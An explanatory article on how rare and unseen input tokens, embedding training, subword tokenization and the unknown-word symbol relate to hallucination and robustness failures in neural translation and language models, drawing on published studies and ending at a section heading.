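# Rare and unseen input tokens as a cause of hallucination and robustness failure in sequence models

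## How sequence models read words, and what makes a word rare or unseen

A sequence model is a neural network that takes in a series of items and either turns it into another series or continues it. Machine translation systems and the large language models behind chatbots are both sequence models. They learn from examples, so how they handle a word depends on how often it appeared in the training text, and most words in any language are rare. When the input contains a word that the model hardly ever saw in training, the error may be local, such as a misspelled name. It may also affect the whole sentence, so that the model writes fluent text unrelated to the input, which researchers call a hallucination.

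### From a sentence to its translation

A neural network computes with numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts text into tokens and replaces each with a number. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a character or a byte that the model reads as one unit. The vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens that the model can read and write, and a token's number is its position in that list and carries no meaning. In the German sentence "das kleine haus ist sehr alt" ("the small house is very old"), every word is common enough to be its own token, so the sentence becomes six numbers, such as 14, 2051, 388, 27, 190 and 946.

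The model represents each token's meaning with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The embeddings form a table with one row per vocabulary entry, and the model looks up row 388 for "haus". Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) used rows of 620 numbers in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*.

The encoder, the part of a translation model that handles the input, turns the six embeddings into six new vectors that also reflect the surrounding words. In the system of Sennrich and colleagues, it processes the sentence once from left to right and once from right to left, then joins the two results at each position. The vector for "haus" therefore contains some information about "kleine" and "alt". An odd token anywhere in the sentence can alter its neighbours' vectors in the same way.

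The decoder, the writing half, produces the translation one token at a time. Before each token it applies attention, a weighted average of the encoder's vectors:

$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the vector for source token $j$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight on that token when the decoder writes output token $i$. To write "house", a well-trained model puts most of the weight on "haus". The decoder combines $c_i$ with its internal state and the word it has just written, and computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which drops the left-to-right and right-to-left passes and builds both the encoder and the decoder around attention. Most current systems are based on it.

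So the decoder works from the source sentence and the English it has written so far. If the source no longer affects its output, the decoder can still continue in good English using only what it has already written.

A decoder-only language model, the usual type behind chatbots, has no separate encoder. The prompt and answer form one sequence, and the model predicts each token from the tokens before it. The first steps are the same: a tokenizer splits the text, the model looks up an embedding for each token, and a Transformer processes the result (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *GlitchPatch*). To get a translation, a user writes the instruction and the German sentence in the prompt, and the model continues the sequence with the English.

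### Why most words are rare

In a long text, the word at frequency rank $r$ occurs about $C/r$ times, where $C$ is a constant that depends on the text. This is Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. About half of the corpus's 50,000 distinct words occur exactly once. Researchers have not settled why languages follow this pattern. *Unzipping Zipf’s law* (Lestrade, 2017) derives it from two facts together, that word classes differ greatly in size and that words differ in how specific they are.

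Adding more text does not remove the long tail of rare words. Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, found that the 2,500 most frequent words make up about 75 percent of each of two large training corpora. In the German training text of Sennrich and colleagues, about 100 million words long, the word at rank 50,000 occurred 60 times and the word at rank 500,000 occurred twice. Given the first count, Zipf's law predicts six occurrences for the second word, so the rarest words are even rarer than the law implies. *Zipf’s, Heaps’ and Taylor’s Laws* reports that frequency also falls more steeply with rank among the very rare words of a large collection of books.

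### What an embedding learns from few occurrences

Embeddings start out random. At each training step, the model makes predictions on a batch of text, and an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's numbers, works out which small change to each number would have reduced the error. This quantity is called the gradient. An input embedding can affect the predictions only if its token is in the batch, so the gradient is exactly zero for every other token. Input embeddings therefore update only when their token occurs, as Han, Song and Park (2026) state in passing in *A Deafening Silence*. The optimizer adjusts the row for "the" at practically every step, but it adjusts the row for a token that occurs three times in the whole training text only about three times, apart from some further changes due to momentum.

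What happens to the row the rest of the time depends on weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the model's numbers slightly at every step. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, pointed out the two outcomes for a token that never occurs. With decay on the embedding table, the row tends to zero; without it, the row stays at its starting value. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, put the shrinkage into a formula:

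$$\|e_T\| = \|e_0\| \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - \eta_t \lambda)$$

The left side is the length of the embedding after $T$ steps, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate (the size of the adjustments) at step $t$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. With a peak learning rate of 0.0004 and $\lambda = 0.1$, each step removes at most 0.004 percent of the length, but about a million steps reduce it to about $10^{-12}$.

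Liu and colleagues checked the formula on OLMoE-1B-7B, a language model with public training data. Its embedding table had 251 rows with lengths near zero, and 250 of these were between 3.23 and 3.50 × 10⁻¹², close to the formula's prediction for a token with no updates. None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million training tokens, while every token in the sample had an embedding length between 0.11 and 0.60. The sample is a tiny fraction of the 5.13 trillion tokens in the training run, so it cannot prove that the 251 tokens never appeared. The tight cluster is stronger evidence, because even a few updates would have scattered the values.

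"Tied" models, which use one table for both input and output embeddings, are an exception. A model uses output embeddings to score each vocabulary entry as a candidate for the next token. Han and colleagues give the gradient for the output embedding of token $t$ as $(p_t - \mathbf{1}[t=y])\,h$, where $p_t$ is the model's probability for the token, $h$ is the model's internal vector at that point, and $\mathbf{1}[t=y]$ is 1 for the correct token $y$ and 0 for all others. For an absent token this gradient is small but never zero, so training pushes the token's output embedding away from $h$ at every step. In tied models, these updates keep the embeddings of unseen tokens at a normal size. Liu and colleagues found near-zero embeddings for tokens that ordinary text can produce in 67 of 190 untied models and in none of 101 tied ones. However, the updates only lower the token's probability as an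 output and carry no information about what the token means.

Training may even lower a rare token's probability too far. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, analysed RMSProp, an optimizer closely related to the widely used Adam, in a simplified model where a token returns at regular intervals. If the interval equals the optimizer's memory span, the token ends up with about 77 percent of the probability that its frequency warrants. At ten times the span, it ends up with about 3 percent. Kar's simulations with random intervals gave a larger shortfall for the rarest tokens.

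The delay also appears during training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the prediction error on individual tokens and found that it usually stays high, drops within a short stretch of training and then levels off. The drop comes substantially later for low-frequency tokens, and for some tokens it has not happened by the end of training. In finished models, *FreqBLiMP* (2026) measured the likelihood that models assign to grammatical sentences as the words get rarer, and found that it fell steadily in every base model. This decline is not a fault in itself, because a good model should assign lower probability to rarer words.

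### Cutting words into pieces

Most words are rare, and one remedy is to replace word tokens with subwords, which are smaller tokens that the model can combine to form rare words. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) builds a subword vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair of units. It began as a compression algorithm, and Sennrich and colleagues adapted it for translation.

Their toy example has four words, "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", each counted once. The procedure starts from single letters, with a dot to mark the end of a word:

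| Merge | low | lowest | newer | wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | l o w · | l o w e s t · | n e w e r · | w i d e r · |
| r + · | l o w · | l o w e s t · | n e w e r· | w i d e r· |
| l + o | lo w · | lo w e s t · | n e w e r· | w i d e r· |
| lo + w | low · | low e s t · | n e w e r· | w i d e r· |
| e + r· | low · | low e s t · | n e w er· | w i d er· |

Every merged pair occurs twice. Several pairs tie at the start, and the choice among them is arbitrary, but by the fourth merge "e" plus "r·" is the only pair that still occurs twice. To encode the new word "lower", the tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the same merges in the same order. This produces "low" and "er·", which are both in the vocabulary. The tokenizer still could not fully encode "lowly", because the toy corpus has no "y".

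Sennrich and colleagues counted 1.75 million distinct words in their German training text, yet a separate test set contained 1,079 words missing from that list. BPE reduced the list to 63,000 units and left no unknown items, while making the text only 12 percent longer. Splitting the text into single characters would have required just 3,000 units but made it more than five times as long.

But BPE keeps strings that are frequent in the text it learns from, and a larger vocabulary includes rarer ones. Kim trained otherwise identical models with vocabularies from 24,000 to 196,000 entries. At 24,000 entries, nearly all of the 2,500 most frequent words were already single tokens, so the extra entries went to rarer strings. As the vocabulary grew, the average loss on the 20,000 rarest words rose from 11.2 to 13.4 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of prediction error), which corresponds to a drop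 in typical probability from one in 72,000 to one in 660,000. The overall loss still fell slightly because frequent words dominate the average, so developers have a good reason to choose large vocabularies even though these contain more rare tokens.

### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

People often say that a model failed on a "rare word" when they mean quite different things.

A word or character that the vocabulary cannot represent is called out-of-vocabulary (OOV). Older systems replaced such items with a single symbol, UNK. In the word-level system of Sennrich and colleagues, "asinine" and the surname "Mirzayeva" both became UNK, so the model had the same embedding for both. That embedding may be well trained, since UNK itself can be frequent, but it holds no information about which word was replaced.

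A rare token is in the vocabulary but seldom occurred in training, so the model can distinguish it from other tokens but has a poor embedding for it. In language models, the extreme cases are called glitch tokens, which Land and Bartolo define as vocabulary entries that are nearly or entirely absent from the training text. Sennrich and colleagues tested milder cases. One of their systems treated the 500,000 most frequent words as single tokens and spelled all others in pairs of characters. Its accuracy fell heavily as words approached rank 500,000, then recovered for the even rarer words beyond it. A second system switched to character pairs at rank 50,000 and stayed more stable. The rarity of the token hurt accuracy more than the rarity of the word. However, they measured accuracy on words that the systems had to write, so the result applies to input words only by analogy.

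A new word made of common subwords is a milder problem, since every piece has a usable embedding. Sennrich and colleagues still count such words as OOV, because they use the term for any word absent from the training text. Their subword systems split "Mirzayeva" into pieces and spelled it correctly in Russian. In an otherwise intact German translation, they rendered "asinine situation" as "Asinin-Situation" instead of "dumme Situation".

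Finally, a combination of words can be new even when every word is familiar. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) added very common words, one at a time, to the start of sentences from the training data. Such a small, deliberate change to the input is called a perturbation. Of the 100 sentences that the model had memorized most strongly, 51 produced a hallucination with at least one of the added words, compared with one of 100 random sentences. No rare token was involved, so rarity is not necessary for hallucination.

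### Hallucination, and how to score a translation

In translation, a hallucination is output "completely untethered from the source material" (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018, *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*). In a language model's answer, the word more broadly means content that neither the input nor the facts support, such as a list of side effects for a medicine that does not exist.

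Raunak and colleagues distinguish two forms of hallucination in translation. A detached hallucination is fluent but unrelated to the source. For a German sentence meaning that only more rigorous controls could detect something, one of their models produced a translation that began "blood alone moves the wheel of history". An oscillatory hallucination is an inadequate translation that repeats the same phrase. A sentence about the production of 30 million pizzas in 1995 became a text about the US that "has been in the past two decades, but has been in the same position", and so on. For most of the models in that experiment, the researchers had added mismatched sentence pairs to the training data to provoke such errors.

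The usual yardstick for translation quality is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 (some papers write 0 to 1) for the overlap of words and phrases between a translation and a reference. It takes the shares of the translation's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the reference, forms their geometric mean, and applies a penalty if the translation is too short. A repeated word counts only as often as the reference contains it. Suppose a system renders the German sentence from above as "the small house is quite old", and the reference has "very". Five of six words match, three of five pairs, two of four triples and one of three runs of four:

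$$\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\cdot\tfrac{3}{5}\cdot\tfrac{2}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.54$$

That one near-synonym lowers the score to 54, which is why researchers usually compute BLEU over a whole test set. Vaswani and colleagues scored 28.4 on a standard English–German test, a record at the time. A detached hallucination scores close to zero, but a handful of them barely change the score for thousands of sentences. Sennrich and colleagues suspected that BLEU also understates the importance of rare and unseen words, which made up only 9 to 11 percent of their test sets but tend to carry the central information in a sentence.

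A reader may not notice the error either. GDELT Project's *Experiments With Machine Translation* gives a real example from Marathi, an Indian language with comparatively little training data. The source sentence reports that the United Nations human rights office in Colombia is following the situation of strikers and calling for dialogue. The English output is about children who grew up to serve at a branch office of Jehovah's Witnesses in the United States. Nobody has traced this error to a particular token, so the example illustrates the kind of failure but doesn't establish its cause. GDELT Project observes that anyone who did not know the source would take the output for a nearly flawless translation. If the model had instead written "UNK" in a sentence about Colombia, the reader would have known that a word was missing and roughly where. A program could also have tried to fill the gap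 from a dictionary, as the baseline system of Sennrich and colleagues did.

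## The unknown-word symbol in early neural translation

Neural translations often contained the symbol "UNK" in 2014, when neural networks first caught up with older translation methods. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) translated English news into French with a vocabulary of 160,000 English and 80,000 French words, and replaced every word outside these vocabularies with UNK. One output begins "Ulrich UNK, membre du conseil d'administration du constructeur automobile Audi", where UNK stands for the surname Hackenberg. The rest of the long sentence, about collecting mobile phones before board meetings, is a sensible translation.

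### Why vocabularies stayed small

The bottleneck was the output. To write a word, the decoder scores every entry in the target vocabulary $V$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(y_t = k) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot \phi_t + b_k)}{\sum_{m \in V} \exp(w_m \cdot \phi_t + b_m)}$$

Here $\phi_t$ is the decoder's internal vector at step $t$, $w_k$ is the output embedding of word $k$, and $b_k$ is a learned constant. The sum has one term for each word in the vocabulary, and the system must recompute it for each of the 20 to 30 words in a typical sentence. Sutskever and his co-authors trained on eight graphics processors for about ten days and used four of them only for this calculation.

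Processing an input word takes only one table lookup, however long the table is, so the source vocabulary could be larger than the target vocabulary. *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Sutskever and colleagues, 2014) used 200,000 English words but only 40,000 or 80,000 French ones. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014), which introduced attention to translation, kept 30,000 words in each language.

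Jean, Cho and colleagues (2014), in *On Using Very Large Target Vocabulary for Neural Machine Translation*, found that a shortlist of the 30,000 most frequent French words covered 94.6 percent of the words in a news test set. For German, which forms compounds freely, the figure was 87.9 percent. Expanding the German vocabulary to 500,000 words raised coverage to 96.1 percent, and including every word in the training text would have raised it only to 97.3 percent. About one German word in 37 would therefore be missing from any word-level vocabulary built from that text. Because sentences are long, even a small share of unknown words adds up. With a 40,000-word French vocabulary, Luong and colleagues counted an average of 1.33 unknown words per reference sentence.

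### How far quality fell

Sutskever and colleagues sorted their test sentences by the average frequency rank of the words and plotted BLEU against it. Luong and colleagues compared the same system with the best statistical entry in that year's WMT, an annual translation competition, and found that the neural system did better on sentences made of frequent words and worse on sentences with many rare ones. A phrase-based statistical system, the standard method before neural networks, assembles translations from a huge table of phrase pairs found in the training data. It can keep a phrase that occurred only once, so it has much less need of a vocabulary shortlist.

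Three other studies compared BLEU scores on the whole test set with scores on only the sentences without unknown words: Bahdanau et al., Cho et al. (2014) in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, and *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation* (2016). All three tested English-to-French translation and also reported scores for a statistical system.

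| Neural system | All sentences | No unknown words | Neural gain | Statistical gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | 13.92 | 23.45 | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| The same, sentences of 10–20 words | 20.99 | 27.03 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Bahdanau and colleagues | 28.45 | 36.15 | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation* | 37.7 | 40.3 | 2.6 | 0.5 |

The gain of 9.5 points is misleading because short sentences are more likely to be free of unknown words, and the network of Cho and colleagues did badly on long ones, since it compressed the whole source sentence into a single vector. Among sentences of 10 to 20 words, the network's gain exceeds the statistical system's by only 2.6 points, compared with 7.2 for all lengths. The model of Bahdanau and colleagues handled long sentences well, but they prevented it from producing UNK only when they scored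 the sentences without unknown words, which favours that score. The 2016 system has the cleanest comparison because its subset without unknown words was hardly easier for the statistical system, so most of the neural gain comes from the absence of unknown words.

BLEU also falls for a trivial reason, which is that UNK never matches the reference. With 5.4 percent of French words outside the vocabulary, a run of $n$ words contains no unknown word with a probability of about $0.946^n$. The geometric mean over runs of one to four words is

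$$0.946^{(1+2+3+4)/4} = 0.946^{2.5} \approx 0.87$$

so the missing words alone should lower BLEU by about 13 percent. The statistical system scored 7 percent lower on all sentences than on those without unknown words, so the full set was somewhat harder in any case. Together these two effects predict a drop of 19 percent, and the system of Bahdanau and colleagues dropped by 21 percent. This is rough arithmetic, since unknown words do not scatter at random. Still, it leaves little room for damage to the rest of the sentence, at least on average. A few outright hallucinations among the 3,003 test sentences would not show up in such a figure.

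### Copying or looking up the missing word

If the main loss in a translation is a single missing word, a program can try to supply that word afterwards, as the method of Luong and colleagues does.

1. An alignment program estimates, from word statistics, which English word each French word translates in the 12 million training pairs.
2. The researchers build a dictionary from these links. It includes a word pair only if the program linked it more than 100 times.
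3. In the French training text, they replace each out-of-vocabulary word with a token that means "unknown" and also encodes an offset. If the French word is at position $j$ and its English source at position $i$, the offset is $j - i$, between −7 and 7. One further token covers words with no partner within that distance.
4. The network trains on this text and learns to write the offset tokens like any other word.
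5. After translation, a small program uses each offset to find the English word and inserts its most probable dictionary translation. If the dictionary has no entry, the program copies the English word.

For example, a human translated "The ecotax portico in Pont-de-Buis" as "Le portique écotaxe de Pont-de-Buis". The third French word, "écotaxe", comes from the second English word, "ecotax", so its offset is 1. The program subtracts 1 from the French word's position to find "ecotax", then looks it up in a dictionary. The place name is the same in both languages, so the program can copy it without a dictionary.

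Offsets worked better than simply pairing the first unknown French word with the first unknown English word and so on, which gained only 0.8 BLEU points. Pairing in order cannot handle "portique", because "portico" was in the larger English vocabulary and so was not unknown. Offsets gained 2.3 to 2.8 points with a French vocabulary of 40,000 words and 1.6 to 1.9 with one of 80,000. On the 500 sentences with the most rare words, the gain was 4.8 points. The best system scored 37.5, just above the best statistical entry's 37.0. More accurate networks gained more from the repair because they pointed to the right source word more often.

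Jean and colleagues used attention instead of offsets to replace unknown-word symbols. They took the source word with the largest attention weight, looked up its translation if it began with a lowercase letter, and otherwise copied it. This raised BLEU from 29.97 to 33.08 for translation into French and from 16.46 to 18.97 for German. They also trained systems with 500,000-word vocabularies, which was feasible because each training step computed the sum over a small part of the vocabulary. With the same replacement method, the larger vocabulary scored about a point higher than the smaller one for French, but its score of 18.89 for German was no better than that of the 50,000-word system. *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016), from a commercial translation company, describes the attention method as general practice and adds that the company was testing networks that learn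 to handle unknown words themselves.

The repair depends on finding the right source word. In one sentence from Luong and colleagues, the Mozambican party Renamo was "abandoning" a peace accord, but the offset pointed to "was", so the French translation stated that Renamo was the peace accord. Attention can be less reliable than these offsets. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared the highest attention weight with the links from an alignment program. The two agreed for 72 to 78 percent of words in five translation directions, but for only 15 percent from German to English. In an example sentence from the German-to-English system, the attention weights were all off by one place, though the translations were good. Copying by attention in that system would often have inserted a neighbouring word.

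Even when the system looks up the right source word, the dictionary supplies a fixed form, which may not agree with the rest of the sentence. Luong and colleagues present "la chirurgie orthopédiques" as a success, although it pairs a singular noun with a plural adjective. A word in one language also doesn't always correspond to a single word in the other. The German for "health research institutes" is one word, "Gesundheitsforschungsinstitute", but the dictionary system of Sennrich and colleagues wrote "Forschungsinstitute", which leaves out "health".

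Repairing the output cannot recover information that the encoder never received. In the system of Luong and colleagues, every unknown English word still entered the network as the same UNK, so the decoder had to choose the surrounding verbs, genders and prepositions without access to the original word's meaning.

### What subwords changed

Subwords addressed the problem in both the encoder, which now received pieces of the rare word, and the decoder, which could build one from pieces. Sennrich and colleagues had reason to expect this to work. Of 100 rare words they examined in their German training text, 56 were compounds, 21 were names, 6 were loanwords and 5 had a regular prefix or suffix, and a translator could in principle handle all of these piece by piece.

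They then scored the words in their systems' German and Russian output by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of output words that match the reference) and recall (the share of reference words that appear in the output). "Rare" here means outside the 50,000 most frequent words, and "unseen" means absent from the training text.

| System | German, rare | German, unseen | Russian, rare | Russian, unseen |
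|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, with UNK left in place | 20.4 | 0.0 | 25.2 | 0.0 |
| Words, with dictionary and copying | 36.8 | 36.8 | 26.5 | 6.6 |
| Subwords (BPE learned on both languages together) | 41.8 | 33.6 | 29.7 | 18.3 |

Subword units scored higher on rare words in both German and Russian. On unseen words, they nearly tripled the score for translation into Russian, where a copied English name is in the wrong alphabet. Copying still scored higher on unseen words for translation into German because so many of them are names.

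The German result also hides a change in the kind of error. When the dictionary system wrote an unseen word, it matched the reference 61 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the subword system, although the subword system found slightly more of the unseen words overall. The subword system never leaves a gap, so it may invent a word where the dictionary system would have written UNK or copied the source.

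Sennrich and colleagues examined a system with separate subword vocabularies for English and Russian that translated "rakfisk", a Norwegian fish dish, as the Russian equivalent of "prafisk". The tokenizer had split the word into "rak", "f" and "isk". They traced the error to training words such as "prakriti", which were split at different points in the two languages, so that the English piece "rak" lined up with the Russian piece for "pra". The network had therefore learned a false translation of "rak", rather than too little about it. When they learned one set of merges for both languages, the splits became more consistent and the error disappeared.

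### Accuracy by word frequency

By 2017 subwords were standard, but neural systems still had a reputation for failing on rare words. Koehn and Knowles tested this by comparing two German–English systems that both scored 34.5 BLEU overall, a neural one with BPE and a phrase-based one. They aligned each German word with its translation and checked whether the reference contained that translation.

| Occurrences of the German word in training | Neural, percent correct | Statistical, percent correct |
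|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 53.2 |
| One | 52.2 | 48.6 |
| All words together | 70.3 | 70.1 |

The neural system was better on the rarest words, so its reputation for handling them poorly was out of date. But both systems did worst on words that had occurred exactly once in the training data, worse even than on words that had never occurred, and it would be odd if seeing one example made a word harder to translate.

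The kinds of words probably explain part of this. Koehn and Knowles sorted 100 words from each group by hand and found 12 numbers and 7 adjectives or verbs among the unseen words, compared with 4 numbers and 16 adjectives or verbs among the words seen once. A system can usually copy a number. German adjectives and verbs take many endings, and at most frequencies both systems translated them less accurately than nouns and dropped them more often. Frequency alone is therefore a poor predictor of how well a word will be translated. The rare surname "Elabdellaoui", for example, was reproduced correctly although the tokenizer split it into six pieces.

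The neural system also left out more words than the statistical one, 3,769 of 64,379 compared with 2,274. Very frequent and very infrequent words were left out most often.

The neural system's errors were also harder to notice. One German sentence said that police "closed in on" a man, using the verb "einkesselte", which neither system had seen in training. The statistical system left the verb in German. The neural system received it as four pieces, "ein", "kes", "sel" and "te", and wrote that police "stabbed" him. Its translation was fluent and otherwise correct.

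Nguyen and Chiang (2017), in *Improving Lexical Choice in Neural Machine Translation*, describe a typical fault of neural translation, in which the network replaces a rare word with one that fits the context but not the source. They attribute it to the continuous space in which networks represent words. One of their two remedies was a more direct connection from the source words to the output, so that the network could memorize rare translations. On eight language pairs with small training sets, of 100,000 to 8 million words, their changes raised scores by up to 4.3 BLEU points. A bias in the output may also contribute. Practitioners complain that translation models underestimate rare words, according to *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018). If they do, the decoder will tend to choose a common verb when no verb is clearly the most probable.

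### Unseen words, judged by hand

An automatic check against one reference counts every synonym as an error. Araabi, Monz and Niculae (2022), in *How Effective is Byte Pair Encoding for Out-Of-Vocabulary Words*, had people judge the translations instead. They trained Transformers with BPE to translate German, Russian and Romanian into English, drew 400 unseen words per language and labelled each translation as correct (including synonyms), partly correct (including those with a single spelling mistake) or wrong. The systems translated roughly 60 percent of the words. This is close to Koehn and Knowles's figure, although the judging was more lenient and the networks were newer.

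Accuracy again varied by word type. Names had the fewest wrong translations, especially from German and Romanian, which share the Latin alphabet with English. New inflected forms had the lowest rate of correct translations in all three languages. The system accurately translated 56 percent of the German compounds, which BPE should handle well.

The results looked much better when measured by BLEU, and on that measure alone, BPE with few merges would have seemed to solve the problem. Araabi and colleagues made more Romanian words unseen by replacing the least frequent ones in the training text with UNK, until 32 percent of the distinct words in the test set were unseen. The BLEU score of a word-level system fell sharply, while that of a system with 10,000 BPE merges stayed close to its original value. Putting the same number of UNK tokens at random places in the training text did not lower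 the score, so the loss came from the missing words and not from the presence of the symbol.

Human ratings of whole sentences count against that conclusion. Araabi and colleagues took published ratings, from 0 to 100, for two strong systems in the 2019 WMT competition and grouped the sentences by how many unseen words they contained. The table gives the median ratings.

| Unseen words in the sentence | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
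|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakh to English | 78 | 74 | 70 | 69 |
| Russian to English | 92 | 90 | 80 | 62 |

Scores drop only slightly on sentences with one unseen word, but the Russian system scores 30 points lower on sentences with three or more. Some of that drop is surely due to length, since sentences with three unseen words tend to be long and difficult anyway.

The evidence is mixed on whether the rarity of the pieces mattered. Systems with 10,000 merges did better on unseen words than systems with 37,000, which is what we would expect if larger vocabularies contain poorly trained entries. But Araabi and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the pieces of correctly and wrongly translated words had occurred in training, either alone or in runs of up to five. The decoder did pay more attention to correctly translated words, though this may be either a cause of good translation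 or just a sign of it.

### How much of an error gap unknown tokens explain

The failures become more drastic when the whole text is unfamiliar. Koehn and Knowles trained separate German–English systems on law, medicine, software, the Koran and film subtitles. The software system translated the subtitle "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you") as "Switches to paused", and the Koran system translated it as "Take heed of your own souls". The systems shared one subword vocabulary, so many of its entries were probably rare or absent in each system's training text. But topic and style changed along with the words, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of rare words.

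Published counts allow an estimate for a different task, morpheme glossing. Linguists documenting an endangered language label each morpheme, the smallest unit of meaning, with its grammatical function, such as "plural" or "transitive verb". In *Robust Generalization Strategies for Morpheme Glossing in an Endangered Language Documentation Context*, Ginn and Palmer (2023) trained a small Transformer to do this for Uspanteko, a Mayan language, using 5,049 sentences from stories and histories. They tested it on other stories and histories, and on personal anecdotes and advice, where speakers use "I" and "you" more often. Each morpheme was one token, so any morpheme absent from the training text was unknown to the model.

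| | Stories and histories | Anecdotes and advice |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 12,388 | 13,818 |
| Unknown tokens | 527 (4.3%) | 1,322 (9.6%) |
| Wrong labels | 1,910 (15.4%) | 3,447 (24.9%) |
| Wrong labels on unknown tokens | 376 (3.0%) | 854 (6.2%) |

The share of unknown tokens more than doubled in the new genres, and the error rate rose by 9.5 percentage points. Suppose that every error on an unknown token disappeared:

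$$\frac{3447 - 854}{13818} - \frac{1910 - 376}{12388} \approx 18.8\% - 12.4\% = 6.4\%$$

The gap would shrink by about a third, from 9.5 to 6.4 points. The rest comes from known tokens, on which the error rate rose from 12.9 to 20.8 percent.

This calculation generously assumes that the model would label every unknown token correctly, though it makes many mistakes on tokens it knows. If unknown tokens only became as easy as known ones in the same texts, the gap would shrink by less than a fifth, to 7.8 points. In practice, Ginn and Palmer achieved a much smaller improvement. They trained a second model on sequences of labels to guess the label of an unknown morpheme from the labels around it, and accuracy on the new genres rose from 75.1 to 75.3 percent.

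Another assumption may make the estimate too low: the calculation treats unknown tokens as causing errors only on their own labels, so it leaves every error on a known token in place. The model uses the surrounding tokens to choose each label, so an unknown morpheme may also cause mistakes on its neighbours. If so, eliminating the errors caused by unknown tokens would close more than a third of the gap. Counts like these cannot show whether this happens, so testing it requires an experiment that changes one token and keeps the rest of the sentence the same.

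## One added word: the insertion experiments of 2018 and 2021

In 2018, Agarwal and colleagues took sentences that a German–English system translated acceptably and translated each again with different single tokens added. For 73 percent of the sentences in a news test set, at least one addition made the system produce a translation that shared almost no words with the first.

### The insertion test

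The system was a small version of GNMT, Google's neural translation design of the time. It had a BPE vocabulary and was built from LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one token at a time and carry a memory along. An online summary of the research, *Hallucination*, describes the test in enough detail to reconstruct it:

1. The researchers choose the tokens to add: the 100 most common ones, the 100 least common, 100 random ones from the rest, and punctuation marks.
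2. The system translates every test sentence. The researchers discard sentences whose translations score 0.09 or less on an adjusted version of BLEU.
3. They insert one token into a remaining sentence, either at the beginning, at the end, just before the last token or at a random place in the middle, and the system translates the result.
4. They compare the new translation with the old one. If the adjusted BLEU score is 0.01 or less, they count a hallucination.

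Adjusted BLEU ranges from 0 to 1, ignores sequences of three and four words, and gives single words a little more weight than pairs. It rises when two translations share even a few words, so a score of 0.01 means that they share practically none. This threshold excludes milder failures, such as a translation that starts well and goes wrong halfway through. It also includes outputs that are not fluent. Some of the counted translations repeated a phrase, stayed largely in German or skipped to the end of the sentence.

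The figure of 73 percent is easy to misread, because each sentence had so many chances to fail. Some 300 tokens in four positions make about 1,200 altered versions of a sentence. If every version had the same independent chance $p$ of causing a hallucination, then

$$1 - (1-p)^{1200} = 0.73 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.0011$$

and one failure in about 900 insertions would be enough. Insertions into the same sentence are not really independent. If some sentences fail again and again, the average rate must be higher than this. Still, what the experiment found is that most sentences have some token that can derail them, which is quite different from most stray tokens derailing a sentence.

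The 73 percent applies to greedy decoding, in which the system always writes the most probable next token. Beam search, which keeps several partial translations and picks the most probable complete one, reduced the share to 48 percent. A vocabulary of 32,000 BPE units also lowered the share significantly. This fits poorly with the idea that rare vocabulary entries cause these failures, since a larger vocabulary contains more of them. A tiny Transformer with two layers hallucinated on only 15 percent of the sentences, although its BLEU score of 17.5 was slightly below that of the LSTM systems. Robustness to a stray token evidently differs from translation quality, but one tiny model is weak evidence for comparing architectures.

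According to *Hallucination*, the most reliable way to provoke a hallucination was to put a common token, not a rare one, at the beginning of the sentence. Perhaps a common word has more influence on its neighbours' vectors because its embedding is well trained. Elsewhere, however, the same summary gives the beginning as the position with the fewest hallucinations. This is probably a slip, because Raunak and colleagues read the 2018 experiments as showing that the first position is the most reliable, and designed their own test accordingly.

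Training on disturbed text helped most. Agarwal and colleagues added a token to every training sentence and trained on both versions, which doubled the training set and significantly reduced hallucinations. But the gain was largest for the token types and positions that the extra data covered. The system seems to have learned to ignore particular disturbances rather than to keep to the source, which would have been much more useful.

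The researchers also suspected that the decoder contributed to hallucinations. An LSTM decoder feeds its state back into itself at each step, so a small difference at the start can grow, as in a chaotic system. If chaotic behavior was the cause, a decoder incapable of it should have hallucinated less. It hallucinated considerably more, and Raunak and colleagues regard this line of work as inconclusive.

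### Memorized sentences

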